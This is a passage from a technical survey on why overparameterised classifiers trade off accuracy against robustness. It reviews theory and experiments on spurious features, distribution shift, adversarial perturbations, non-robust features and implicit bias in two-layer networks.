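Relying on the spurious feature alone requires a shorter vector than relying on the other feature alone if fewer than about 13% of the examples are exceptions. The shortest vector overall uses both features, but it relies more on the one that requires the shorter vector by itself.

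Sagawa and colleagues note that once a model can classify every training example correctly, training leads to the same classifier whether or not the minority examples are upweighted. A model without noise coordinates cannot memorise examples, so it would have a large loss on the upweighted minority examples if it relied on the spurious feature.

Their theorem states that with enough noise coordinates the worst-group error is at least 2/3, while without them it is below 1/4 given unlimited data. The theorem requires that at most one training example in 2,001 belong to a minority group and that there be at least 100 such examples, so the training set needs more than 200,000 examples. The image experiments suggest that much milder imbalance is enough in practice.

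The theory also suggests fixing this by discarding majority examples until all groups are the same size. On CelebA this leaves only 3.4% of the training pictures. A large network trained on them had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%, compared with 25.6% and 11.3% for the best upweighted network. With this *subsampling*, larger models did better on both measures.

Subsampling provides strong evidence that the number of parameters alone is not to blame. It leaves the network unchanged and raises the number of parameters per training example about 29-fold, yet worst-group accuracy improves. Average and worst-group accuracy still conflict, however. With ordinary training on all the data, the widest CelebA network had an average error of only 4.6%.

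### Ordinary training

Upweighting and subsampling both require knowing each training example's group. In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) studied ordinary training when the groups are unknown. They varied the width and depth of several image networks and of BERT, a language model. The tasks were Waterbirds, two CelebA tasks and MultiNLI, in which the model must identify how one sentence relates logically to another. In MultiNLI, words such as "never" are a spurious sign of contradiction.

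Larger models did not have a higher worst-group error in any of these comparisons. Among networks pre-trained on another large data set, larger ones had a lower worst-group error on Waterbirds and MultiNLI. On Waterbirds, the error was about 18% lower for a pre-trained ResNet with 152 layers than for one with 18. Size had little effect on the CelebA tasks or in networks trained from scratch.

These results are compatible with those of Sagawa and colleagues, who also tried ordinary training. Their worst-group error was then above 50% on CelebA and about 44% on Waterbirds at every model size, so extra parameters had little room to make it worse. Large size seems to cancel the benefit of upweighting, but it doesn't create the reliance on the spurious feature.

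Worst-group accuracy also remains low despite the gains from size that Pham and colleagues report. They list 39.5% on Waterbirds for ordinary training, compared with 84.6% for *group DRO*, which minimises the loss on the worst group and needs group labels. Some of the gains may come from pre-training, since size helped only in pre-trained networks. A larger pre-trained network may provide better features for recognising birds. The Waterbirds training set contains only 56 waterbirds on land, too few to learn much about them from scratch.

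More recent theory explains why ordinary training uses spurious features at all. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) measures a model's reliance on these features by changing the core part of an input, such as a boat, while keeping the background, and checking how closely the output still follows the original label. It proves a trade-off between this reliance and the test loss on data like the training data. A background that usually appears with boats helps identify them when the test pictures have the same pattern, so a model that doesn't use it may lose some average accuracy whatever its size.

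### Parameters or exact fit?

Sagawa and colleagues found that a strong ridge penalty, which stops large upweighted models from fitting the training data exactly, lowered the models' worst-group error but raised their average error. On CelebA, a small network still had the lowest worst-group error, so exact fitting may not account for all the harm.

Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022), in *Malign Overfitting*, separate exact fitting from size more cleanly. Their data come from several environments, such as hospitals, and an input with label $y$ in environment $\theta$ is

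$$x = y\mu_c + y\theta\mu_s + \text{noise}.$$

The core direction $\mu_c$ predicts the label in the same way in every environment. The spurious direction $\mu_s$, orthogonal to $\mu_c$, predicts the label with a strength and sign that depend on $\theta$, a number between $-1$ and $1$. The training data come from two environments and have more input dimensions than examples. The aim is a linear classifier that works in every environment, so its weight vector $w$ should be orthogonal to $\mu_s$. Wald and colleagues call such a classifier *invariant*.

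Suppose that $\theta$ is 1 in one training environment and 1/2 in the other, and write the classifier as $w = \sum_i \beta_i y_i x_i$. The proof shows that any other component of $w$ has a negligible effect. If we ignore the averaged noise,

$$w^\top\mu_c \approx \|\mu_c\|^2\sum_i\beta_i, \qquad w^\top\mu_s \approx \|\mu_s\|^2\sum_i\beta_i\theta_i.$$

Invariance requires $\sum_i\beta_i\theta_i = 0$, so some of the $\beta_i$ must be negative. In high dimensions, however, a training example's score depends mostly on its own noise, so the classifier gets example $i$ right by a clear margin only if $\beta_i$ is positive. Getting every training example right by a clear margin therefore requires all the $\beta_i$ to be positive, which makes $w$ point partly along $\mu_s$. If $w^\top\mu_s \ge w^\top\mu_c$, the classifier does no better than chance in some environment with negative $\theta$.

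The theorem covers every learning rule that separates the training data with a margin above some positive threshold, however small. For each threshold, there are settings in which such a rule has an error of at least 1/2 in its worst environment with 99% probability. In the same settings, a rule that does not interpolate gets this error below any chosen target.

That rule first uses half the data to fit a separate classifier for each environment, roughly $w_1 = \mu_c+\mu_s$ and $w_2 = \mu_c+\tfrac12\mu_s$ in the example. It then uses the other half to combine them so that examples with label $+1$ get the same average score in both environments. The combination is $w_2-\tfrac12w_1$, which cancels the spurious part and leaves about $\tfrac12\mu_c$. This combination puts negative weight on the examples used to fit $w_1$, so the rule will typically misclassify some of them.

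Both kinds of rule use the same data and return a classifier with the same number of weights, so in this model the exact fit causes the failure. Surplus dimensions matter because they make an exact fit possible. At least one invariant classifier, $\mu_c$, fits all the training data, but no rule can reliably tell it apart from the other exact fits. The second stage of the remedy does limit the number of parameters, since it adjusts only two numbers, but the final classifier is as large as before, and in simulations the method kept working as the dimension grew. Five existing methods for avoiding spurious features helped at first but lost their advantage over ordinary training as the dimension grew and they began to interpolate.

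Wald and colleagues also tested the idea on Waterbirds, varying the number of random features. They penalised the classifier for missing positive examples more often on one background than on the other. In a single-stage classifier, the penalty reduced this difference only until the classifier had about 1,000 features and could interpolate. In the two-stage version, it reduced the difference by 20% on average at every size. The gain is modest, and because the features were fixed, the experiment does not show how a network that learns its features would behave.

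### Distribution shifts where extra parameters help

Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021), in *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression*, prove that overparameterisation can make a model more robust to *covariate shift*, in which the distribution of inputs differs between training and testing but the relation between input and label stays the same. They use a random-features model with ordinary training, and their labels are a linear function of normally distributed inputs, plus noise. In this setting, adding surplus parameters never raises test error under the shift, although it can raise part of that error (the bias) if the shift also changes the overall scale of the inputs. They also find that error on shifted data is linearly related to error on unshifted data across models with different numbers of surplus parameters.

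Covariate shift excludes the problem that Sagawa and colleagues study because it requires the relation between input and label to stay fixed. If a test set contains more waterbirds on land than the training set, a land background becomes weaker evidence for a landbird, so that relation has changed. Tripuraneni and colleagues also assume that every input direction is equally likely to matter for the label, so no direction is spurious and better estimates of the rule help everywhere.

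*On the Benefits of Over-parameterization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Hao, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result for models that overfit benignly. As the data grow in their random-features model, the standard error approaches the best possible value, but the error on shifted data stays above its best value by a constant amount. Adding parameters reduces this excess. They connect the result with the finding that *ensembles*, which combine the predictions of several models, also do better under distribution shift.

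The effect of overparameterisation also depends on which directions of the input shift. *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift* (2024) studies inputs with a few high-variance directions that carry the signal and many low-variance ones. Let $R$ be the effective number of low-variance directions and $n$ the number of training examples. The minimum-norm interpolant tolerates an increase in the variance of the low-variance directions as long as the increase grows more slowly than $R/n$. With 1,000 examples, raising $R$ from 100,000 to a million raises $R/n$ from 100 to 1,000. Extra parameters give no such protection if the variance of the signal directions changes.

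### Adversarial training and spurious features

Moayeri and colleagues reported in 2022 that adversarial training can increase a model's reliance on spurious features, making it more robust to adversarial perturbations but less robust to distribution shift. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) finds that the effect depends on the attack and the data.

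They study a linear classifier with a core feature that always matches the label and a spurious feature that matches it with probability $\zeta$. The *separability* of a feature is the squared distance of its class averages from zero, relative to its noise, so a more separable feature makes the classes easier to tell apart. To make the mathematics tractable, they replace adversarial training with two steps. They first fit a classifier to clean data, then use it to perturb the data and fit a second classifier to the result. They test both classifiers on data where the spurious feature carries no information about the label.

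Perturbations measured in the $\ell_2$ norm generally made the second classifier worse on these test data. With $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, it was also worse if $\zeta$ was high and the spurious feature was more separable, but it was often better if $\zeta$ was moderate or if the core feature was more separable.

A rough calculation explains the pattern. An $\ell_\infty$ attack shifts both features by the same amount, so the weaker signal loses a larger share of its strength. If the spurious feature has an average size of $\mu$ on the side it indicates, its average signal for the label is $(2\zeta-1)\mu$, because the examples where it indicates the wrong label partly cancel the rest. The table uses a shift of 0.01 and noise with a standard deviation of 1.

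| Core average | Spurious average $\mu$ | $\zeta$ | Core signal lost | Spurious signal lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 95% | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| 1 | 2 | 60% | 1.0% | 2.5% |
| 2 | 1 | 95% | 0.5% | 1.1% |

In the first row, the core feature loses more, so the second classifier relies more on the spurious one. The other two rows show the reverse. An $\ell_2$ attack instead shifts each feature in proportion to its weight in the first classifier. That classifier gives the spurious feature less weight relative to its signal than it gives the core feature, so the core feature loses a larger share of its signal.

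Overparameterisation plays no part in this conflict. The classifier in the experiments has only two input features, and the theory assumes that it is the best linear classifier for the training distribution, as if data were unlimited. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the experiment with perturbations at every training step. However, they tested the theory only on synthetic data, and it is hard to measure how separable the features of real photographs are.

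### Robustness to several kinds of attack

Robustness to one kind of attack can also conflict with robustness to another. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) proves this for a simple data distribution that combines one strong feature with many weak ones.

Suppose the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and the first coordinate of the input equals $y$ in 95% of cases and $-y$ in the rest. Each of 10,000 other coordinates is normally distributed with mean $0.03y$ and standard deviation 1. One attacker can change every coordinate by up to 0.06, which is an $\ell_\infty$ attack. The other can make changes whose absolute sizes add up to at most 2, which is an $\ell_1$ attack.

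| The classifier uses | Error, no attack | Error, $\ell_\infty$ attack | Error, $\ell_1$ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sign of the first coordinate | 5% | 5% | 100% |
| The sign of the sum of the others | 0.13% | 99.87% | 0.14% |

The $\ell_\infty$ attacker can barely move the first coordinate but can reverse the average of all the others. The $\ell_1$ attacker can flip the first coordinate but has too small a budget to affect the sum of the others.

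No classifier can resist both the $\ell_\infty$ and the $\ell_1$ attack. Consider an input whose first coordinate is $+1$ and whose other coordinates look like those of a typical $-1$ example. It could be a $+1$ example after an $\ell_\infty$ attack or a $-1$ example after an $\ell_1$ attack. These two kinds of attacked example have exactly the same distribution, so whichever label the classifier chooses, it is wrong in one of the two cases. The same argument works for the other combinations of signs, so the two robust error rates add up to at least 100%. This holds for any number of parameters and any amount of data.

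These attacks break the consistency condition of Raghunathan and colleagues, because they change which label is most likely for the input. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the conflict is unavoidable in photographs, which people can still recognise after small changes of both kinds. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, Tramèr and Boneh did find that networks trained against several attacks were less robust to each one than networks trained against that attack alone. This conflict could come from the data, as in their theorem, but limited capacity or too few training pictures could also cause it.

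### Are the required invariances incompatible?

In *Position*, Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026) propose a common explanation for such conflicts. They describe each goal as a requirement that a model's behaviour stay the same under certain changes. Fairness requires this when a protected attribute such as age changes, privacy when one person's data leaves the training set, and robustness when the environment changes. In their view, conflicts arise because these requirements are incompatible with each other or with accuracy on the training distribution. They argue that knowing which variables cause which others would help, because a model could then ignore only the relations that should not matter.

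Binkyte and colleagues' definition of robustness concerns distribution shifts and doesn't mention adversarial attacks, but the idea extends easily to attacks and describes Tramèr and Boneh's example well. In that example, no classifier that does better than chance can be stable under both $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ changes, so causal knowledge would not help. Binkyte and colleagues acknowledge that some conflicts may have no resolution.

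The explanation from incompatible demands also fits the loss of average accuracy when a model stops using a spurious feature. It fits the other cases less well. In Wald and colleagues' model, $\mu_c$ satisfies the invariance requirement and classifies the training data correctly, so the two demands are compatible, but interpolating rules can't find it. In Wang and colleagues' model, a classifier that used only the core feature would ignore the spurious one and, if the two classes were far enough apart, would also resist small perturbations. Whether adversarial training moves towards that classifier depends on $\zeta$ and on the separability of the features, even though the required invariances stay the same. Incompatible demands also cannot explain why, in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, larger networks trained with upweighting did worse than small ones on the same task.

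Binkyte and colleagues support their position by reinterpreting earlier work and running one simulation, in which models predict whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days. A method that knew the simulation's causal graph did best on fairness, privacy and explainability. A method with only partial causal knowledge, trained on several hospitals, did best on a hospital left out of training. They chose the simulated system to illustrate their argument and note that it does not show how general the results are. The simulation also doesn't compare models of different sizes, so it cannot rule out overparameterisation as a cause of similar conflicts elsewhere.

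The training environments can also contain too little information to identify the right invariance. Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, study this in a linear model where a hidden cause affects both the inputs and the label. Suppose there are two inputs, and only the first shifts between training environments. Those shifts make it possible to identify the first input's true effect on the label. But even unlimited data from these environments can't separate the second input's true effect from the correlation due to the hidden cause. If the second input shifts at test time, two models that fit the training environments equally well can have very different errors.

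Kostin and colleagues suggest choosing the model with the lowest worst-case error over all the possibilities consistent with the training data. On gene expression data, this method generalised better than existing ones, and its advantage grew as more of the test data came from unseen environments. As in the finite-data version of the overparameterisation claim, the training data leave something undetermined. But the model in the example has only two parameters, and more data would help only if they came from an environment where the second input also shifts.

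## Does training pick fragile features whatever the size of the network?

A network can also be fragile because of what it learns, whatever its size. Some researchers attribute this fragility to the data, which may contain patterns that predict the label well but that an attacker can easily reverse. Others attribute it to the training procedure, which may produce a fragile network even though a robust one would fit the data equally well.

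### Weak features that an attacker can reverse

The standard example of fragile data comes from *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) and has the same form as Tramèr and Boneh's. The first input coordinate equals the label $y$ with probability $p$ and $-y$ otherwise. Each of $d$ weak coordinates is normally distributed with a small mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1.

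In Tramèr and Boneh's version, the average of the weak coordinates was right 99.87% of the time, but it failed when an attacker changed every coordinate by $2\eta$. Tsipras and colleagues prove that every highly accurate classifier has this problem. If a classifier's standard accuracy is at least $1-\delta$, then under this attack

$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

To see why, suppose $p = 0.95$ and the attacker lowers every weak coordinate of a $+1$ example by $2\eta$. Those coordinates now have exactly the distribution they have in ordinary $-1$ examples, so only the first coordinate differs between the two groups. It is $+1$ in 95% of the attacked examples and in 5% of the ordinary $-1$ examples, so any given input is at most 19 times as likely to occur in the attacked group as in the ordinary one. Answering $+1$ is right for an attacked example and wrong for an ordinary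 one, so a classifier that is wrong on 1% of ordinary $-1$ examples can be right on at most 19% of attacked $+1$ examples.

| Standard accuracy | Highest possible robust accuracy, $p = 0.95$ |
|---|---|
| 95% | 95% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 98% | 38% |
| 99% | 19% |
| 99.87% | 2.5% |

A classifier that uses only the first coordinate reaches the 95% in the top row. The proof covers every function of the input, so the bound holds for any number of parameters. It also holds for any amount of data, even for someone who knows the distribution exactly. If real pictures resembled this model, neither smaller networks nor larger training sets would remove the conflict.

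Tsipras and colleagues also varied the size of the training set for real images. With few examples, adversarial training raised standard accuracy, especially on MNIST. The benefit faded as the training set grew, and standard accuracy eventually fell below that of ordinary training. This is hard to reconcile with the experiment of Raghunathan and colleagues, in which the accuracy gap on CIFAR-10 shrank as data were added. The two trends could both be real, because the experiments used different attacks and, in the one-weight model of Chen and colleagues, the gap can widen before it closes.

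### Non-robust features in photographs

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that photographs contain such patterns. They define a feature as any function $f$ from inputs to numbers, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. A feature is *useful* if its average product with the label, $\mathbb{E}[y f(x)]$, is positive, and *robustly useful* if that average stays positive when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each input. A useful feature that is not robustly useful is a *non-robust feature*. Ordinary training favours features that predict the label, whether or not an attacker can change them.

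Their theory concerns two normally distributed classes with means $\pm\mu$ and the same variances. If the features are independent, the most accurate classifier gives feature $i$ the weight $\mu_i/\sigma_i^2$. In a slightly simplified version of the problem, adversarial training with an $\ell_2$ attack has the same effect as replacing each variance with

$$\tfrac12\sigma_i^2 + \tfrac1\lambda + \sqrt{\tfrac1\lambda\,\sigma_i^2 + \tfrac14\sigma_i^4},$$

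where $1/\lambda$ grows with the attack radius. This matters most for features with a very small variance. Take one feature with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and another with mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.05. The second separates the classes better, but a change of 0.2 reverses it. With $1/\lambda = 0.1$, the formula gives the following results.

| Classifier | Weights | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under an $\ell_2$ attack of 0.2 |
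|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 and 40 | 98.7% | 9.0% |
| Robust | 0.84 and 0.85 | 86.4% | 79.3% |

Here robustness costs 12 points of accuracy in a model with two weights and perfect knowledge of the data.

Ilyas and colleagues could not list the features in photographs, so they used trained networks to separate them. In one experiment, they rebuilt every CIFAR-10 training picture to keep only the features that an adversarially trained network used. They started from a different, randomly chosen picture and adjusted its pixels until the network's last internal layer responded as it did to the original. The rebuilt picture kept the original's label, but the features that the network ignored came mostly from the random starting picture, so they no longer predicted that label. Ilyas and colleagues then trained new networks on the rebuilt pictures without adversarial training and tested them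 on real pictures.

| Training pictures | Training method | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, $\ell_2$ radius 0.25 | Robust accuracy, $\ell_2$ radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Rebuilt from the adversarially trained network | Ordinary | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Rebuilt from an ordinary network | Ordinary | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

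Ordinary training therefore produced some robustness once the data favoured robust features. It recovered less than a third of the adversarially trained network's robust accuracy at radius 0.5, and making the data required that network.

In the other experiment, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training picture within an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5 so that an ordinary network gave it a chosen wrong label, then used that label for training. To a person, the new training set looks like dogs labelled "frog" and frogs labelled "horse". Yet when tested on unaltered pictures, a network trained on it scored well above the 10% expected from guessing. Accuracy was 63.3% when the wrong labels were random and 43.7% when each class always received the next class's label. On Restricted ImageNet, the figures were 87.9% and 64.4%.

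The version with shifted labels is the stronger test because the visible animals point to the wrong answer. A network that learned from them would label real dogs "frog". The network that scored 43.7% gave such shifted answers on only 16.2% of test pictures, so it relied more on the tiny perturbations than on the visible animals.

### Criticisms and later tests

The perturbations might contain faint traces of robust features. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested this by training a linear classifier on the altered pictures using only ten provably robust features. With random labels, it reached 23.5% accuracy on real test pictures, so this leakage explains part of the result. Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, which appears to be the Restricted ImageNet figure. Leakage accounts for a larger share of the CIFAR-10 total, which is 63.3%. With shifted labels, his classifier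 reached only 6.81%, below chance, so he found no leakage there.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that an attack can work without using any feature that helps classify real pictures. He changed the attack so that it fooled one network while ten others, trained from different random starting weights, kept giving the right label. With an $\ell_2$ radius of 2.5, his attack fooled the target network 99.3% of the time but a newly trained network only 1.7% of the time. The usual attack fooled the newly trained network 82.5% of the time. He then repeated the experiment with shifted labels.

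| Perturbations in the training pictures | Accuracy on true labels | Accuracy on shifted labels |
|---|---|---|
| Usual attack on an ordinary network, $\ell_2$ (Ilyas and colleagues) | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Usual attack on an adversarially trained network, $\ell_2$ (Ilyas and colleagues) | 5.8% | 65.5% |
| Usual attack, $\ell_2$ (Nakkiran) | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Usual attack, $\ell_\infty$ (Nakkiran) | 23.7% | 40.4% |
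| Attack that fools only one network, $\ell_2$ (Nakkiran) | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Networks trained on Nakkiran's perturbations learned the visible animals and gave shifted answers. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features. If some do, removing the other causes will not make a network robust. That reply seems right, but the table shows that how strong their effect is depends on the attack. In Nakkiran's $\ell_\infty$ replication, the network relied more on the visible animals than on the perturbations.

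Nakkiran also built a problem with no fragile features. The pictures are entirely black or white, apart from a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. If pixels run from $-1$ to $+1$, a linear classifier can resist changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these pictures until it fitted 99.9% of the labels. Changes of 0.01 per pixel were then enough to change its answer on almost every test picture. It had still been robust after one pass through the data. The fragility here came from fitting label noise, as in the experiments of Sanyal and colleagues.

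Another objection is that non-robust features may be useful only for one kind of training. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested them with self-supervised methods, which learn from unlabelled pictures, for instance by filling in missing patches. They trained networks on pictures containing only robust or only non-robust features, then fitted a linear classifier to what each network had learned. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio of the classifier's accuracy to the accuracy obtained with ordinary pictures, across four training methods, was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. Adversarial examples also transferred well between architectures trained on labels, but poorly between training methods.

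Li, Wang and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to a training method and not real features. Their results do not establish this, because a pattern can predict labels on new pictures without helping to fill in a missing patch, and the networks of Ilyas and colleagues did classify new pictures correctly. But the results of Li, Wang and colleagues suggest that the training objective influences which fragile patterns a network uses. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) propose instead that the perturbations trigger combinations of useful features that overlap inside the network.

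Li, Wang and colleagues also used AutoAttack to attack networks trained on the robust version of CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy was 18.9% at an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5, close to the original 21.85%, and 12.4% at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 4/255. With one self-supervised method, robust accuracy was 0.23%. Choosing the right pictures without changing the training therefore gives modest robustness at best.

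### Does a robust and accurate classifier still exist?

The bound of Tsipras and colleagues, like Tramèr and Boneh's theorem, depends on attacks that break the consistency condition. Imperceptible changes to a photograph do not break it, so human vision suggests that a classifier can still be both accurate and robust.

Tsipras and colleagues respond that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, perhaps because people ignore fragile features that networks use. They add that a perfect classifier may exist even if current networks are nothing like it. A network that falls short of it would still rely on fragile features, and would lose accuracy when robust training removed them. Ilyas and colleagues give a two-feature example in which a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, but training with any standard loss finds one that is accurate but fragile.

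Accepting this reply means abandoning part of the original claim. If a classifier that is both accurate and robust exists, the data do not make the conflict unavoidable, and one has to explain why training does not find that classifier.

### Networks that training makes fragile

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, give an explanation based on implicit bias. They study two-layer ReLU networks,

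$$f(x) = \sum_j v_j\,\max(0,\; w_j^\top x + b_j),$$

where each term is one neuron and training adjusts all the weights. The training procedure is *gradient flow*, or gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on a standard classification loss. The $m$ training inputs have $d$ coordinates and length $\sqrt d$, and lie nearly at right angles to each other.

A robust network exists if there is at least one neuron per training example. In that network, each neuron activates on its own example and is inactive on the others, so an attacker has to move an input by a distance proportional to $\sqrt d$ to change the answer.

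Gradient flow does not find this network. Earlier work had proved that once gradient flow classifies every training example correctly, its parameters approach, in direction, a solution of the first-order conditions for

$$\min_\theta\ \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2 \quad\text{such that}\quad y_i f_\theta(x_i)\ge 1 \text{ for every } i.$$

This is the nonlinear counterpart of the minimum-norm bias in linear regression. For a linear classifier, a small parameter norm means a boundary far from the data. Vardi and colleagues prove that this need not hold in two-layer networks. Every network that satisfies the conditions changes its classification of every training example when the input is moved along $\sum_i y_i x_i$ by a distance of at most order $\sqrt{d/(c^2m)}$, where $c$ is the smaller class's share of the data. The same perturbation, with its sign reversed for one of the classes, works for all examples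 and all such networks.

For example, with $d = 3{,}072$ and 1,024 exactly orthogonal examples split evenly between the classes, the robust network withstands any move shorter than about 13.9. The expression for the trained network gives 3.5, up to a constant factor that the theorem doesn't specify.

The result holds for networks of any width, and in experiments the size of the perturbation needed did not change with width. The theorem requires fewer training examples than input dimensions, but an extension covers larger sets in which few examples lie exactly on the margin. In experiments, the same perturbation also worked with much larger training sets.

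In *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) remove the limit on the number of training examples and prove fragility on new data. Their inputs form $k$ clusters, each with a single label. The cluster centres have length $\sqrt d$ and are nearly at right angles to each other. Given slightly more than $k$ training examples, if gradient flow reaches a low training loss, it ends at a network with low standard error, even if the network has far more parameters than examples. This network fails under perturbations much smaller than $\sqrt d$, although another two-layer network would resist perturbations proportional to $\sqrt d$.

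These networks learn their features, unlike the random-features and very wide networks in earlier theorems. But the theorem describes what happens as the dimension $d$ grows, and its constants are too strict for CIFAR-10, where $d = 3{,}072$. At that dimension, if the clusters are about as wide as their distance from the origin, the stated condition fails even for two clusters. If the centres are exactly orthogonal and the clusters are about $\sqrt d$ times narrower, the condition allows at most nine clusters.

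### Feature averaging

To see what goes wrong in a simpler case, suppose the data form $K$ very tight clusters, half in each class, with centres $\mu_j$ of length 1 at right angles to each other. Any two centres are $\sqrt2$ apart, so a classifier that picks the nearest centre resists any input change shorter than half that distance, about 0.71.

Write $\sigma(t)$ for $\max(0,t)$, and compare a network that averages the clusters of each class with one that gives each cluster its own neuron:

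$$f_{\text{avg}}(x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{j\in +}\mu_j^\top x\Big) - \sigma\Big(\sum_{j\in -}\mu_j^\top x\Big),$$

$$f_{\text{sep}}(x) = \sum_{j\in +}2\,\sigma\big(\mu_j^\top x-\tfrac12\big) - \sum_{j\in -}2\,\sigma\big(\mu_j^\top x-\tfrac12\big).$$

Both output exactly $+1$ at the centres of one class and $-1$ at the centres of the other, so they fit the data equally well. (The averaging network strictly uses sums, but dividing them by the number of clusters would not change any answer.)

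Suppose $K = 100$ and the attacker starts from the centre of a positive cluster. Moving slightly more than 0.01 away from each of the 50 positive centres and towards each of the 50 negative ones reverses the averaging network's classification. These moves are at right angles to each other, so their total length is about $0.01\times\sqrt{100} = 0.1$. In the other network, each neuron does not respond to a match below one half, so small moves towards many clusters do not add up, and the attacker has to move 0.71 to reverse the classification.

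| Clusters $K$ | Change that reverses $f_{\text{avg}}$ | Change that reverses $f_{\text{sep}}$ | Squared parameter length, $f_{\text{avg}}$ | Squared parameter length, $f_{\text{sep}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 5.7 | 17.9 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 11.3 | 71.6 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.71 | 28.3 | 447.2 |

The last two columns use the shortest parameters that give each function in this form. One shared neuron needs much shorter weights than 50 separate ones, so a preference for short parameters favours averaging. More examples from the same clusters would not help, because both networks already classify them correctly.

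Extra width would not help either. Splitting a neuron into several smaller copies changes neither the function nor the squared length, so a very wide network can still compute $f_{\text{avg}}$, which needs only two neurons. The robust network $f_{\text{sep}}$ needs $K$ neurons, so width makes it possible but does not cause training to produce it. Frei and colleagues make the same point about the law of robustness.

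*Feature Averaging* (2024), by Binghui Li and colleagues, proves that gradient descent on two-layer ReLU networks learns averages of cluster centres when the centres are at right angles to each other. It calls this behaviour feature averaging.

### Changing which solution training prefers

If implicit bias causes the fragility, changing the bias should reduce the fragility even if the number of parameters stays the same. Min and Vidal tried this in 2024 with neurons that raise the usual ReLU output to a power $p$ and divide it by $\|w\|^{p-1}$. With $p = 3$, a small match of 0.1 contributes only 0.001. In the example with 100 clusters, separate neurons now have the smaller squared parameter length instead of averaging, at 200 compared with about 1,414, and they resist changes of up to 0.71.

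Min and Vidal analysed how neurons line up with the data early in training, and argued from this that such networks become robust without adversarial training. A 2025 follow-up, *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*, proves this for normally distributed clusters with centres at right angles. Both results show that the choice of neuron can matter, but because they concern shallow networks and very regular data, they don't show how much it matters for photographs.

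Another remedy is to train on finer labels. If the labels identify the cluster instead of the class, the network can't fit them with one average per class and has to tell the clusters apart. *Feature Averaging* proves that a network trained this way learns the individual centres, which give a two-class classifier with the best possible robustness in its setting. Sanyal and colleagues found lower robust error with fine CIFAR-100 labels, which is consistent with this result.

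Averaging is one case of *simplicity bias*, the tendency of training to rely on the simplest pattern that fits. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), Shah and colleagues built data with several features that each predicted the label perfectly. Networks often relied only on the simplest feature, even when the others would have allowed a wider margin.

A preference for simple patterns does not always reduce robustness. In Nakkiran's black and white pictures, the simple rule was robust, and the network became fragile only when it went on to fit the noise. Similarly, the $\ell_\infty$ perturbations that Wang and colleagues studied could help when the core feature was easier to separate. The effect on robustness depends on whether an attacker, or a change of setting, can reverse the easiest pattern in the data.

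### A rival to overparameterisation, or part of the same explanation?

The model of Tsipras and colleagues offers a rival explanation to the finite-data version of the overparameterisation claim. In their model, accuracy and robustness conflict even with unlimited data and any number of parameters, whatever rule is used to choose among solutions.

Implicit bias is better seen as a complementary part of the overparameterisation account. Surplus parameters allow many solutions, and implicit bias determines which one training finds. In the linear problem of Raghunathan and colleagues, the minimum-norm rule plays this role.

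The two theories still differ on whether more ordinary examples would remove the harm. In the linear problem, enough of them determine every parameter and the harm disappears. In the cluster problem, no number of ordinary examples determines what the network should do in the empty space between clusters. Only a method that acts in that space, such as adversarial training, or a change to the labels or neurons, can favour the robust solution.

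The theorems of Vardi and Frei also explain only part of the conflict. They show why ordinary training produces fragile networks, but not why adversarial training lowers standard accuracy. In their settings, an accurate and robust network exists, and adversarial training might find it without losing standard accuracy.

An experiment on CIFAR-100 could separate these explanations. One could train the same architecture on the 20 coarse labels in one set of runs and on the 100 fine labels in another. A third set would split each coarse class into five random groups, to control for the larger number of outputs. Each set would need ordinary and adversarial training at several network widths and dataset sizes, with all scores measured on the coarse classes.

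If fragile features in the data cause the conflict between accuracy and robustness, adversarial training should still reduce accuracy in every set as the data grow, whereas the reduction should shrink if undetermined parameters cause it. If ordinary training averages the subclasses, networks trained on fine labels should be more robust than those trained on random groups, at every width and with every amount of data. More than one of these patterns could appear, since the causes can act together.

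## Are networks fragile because they pack many features into few dimensions?

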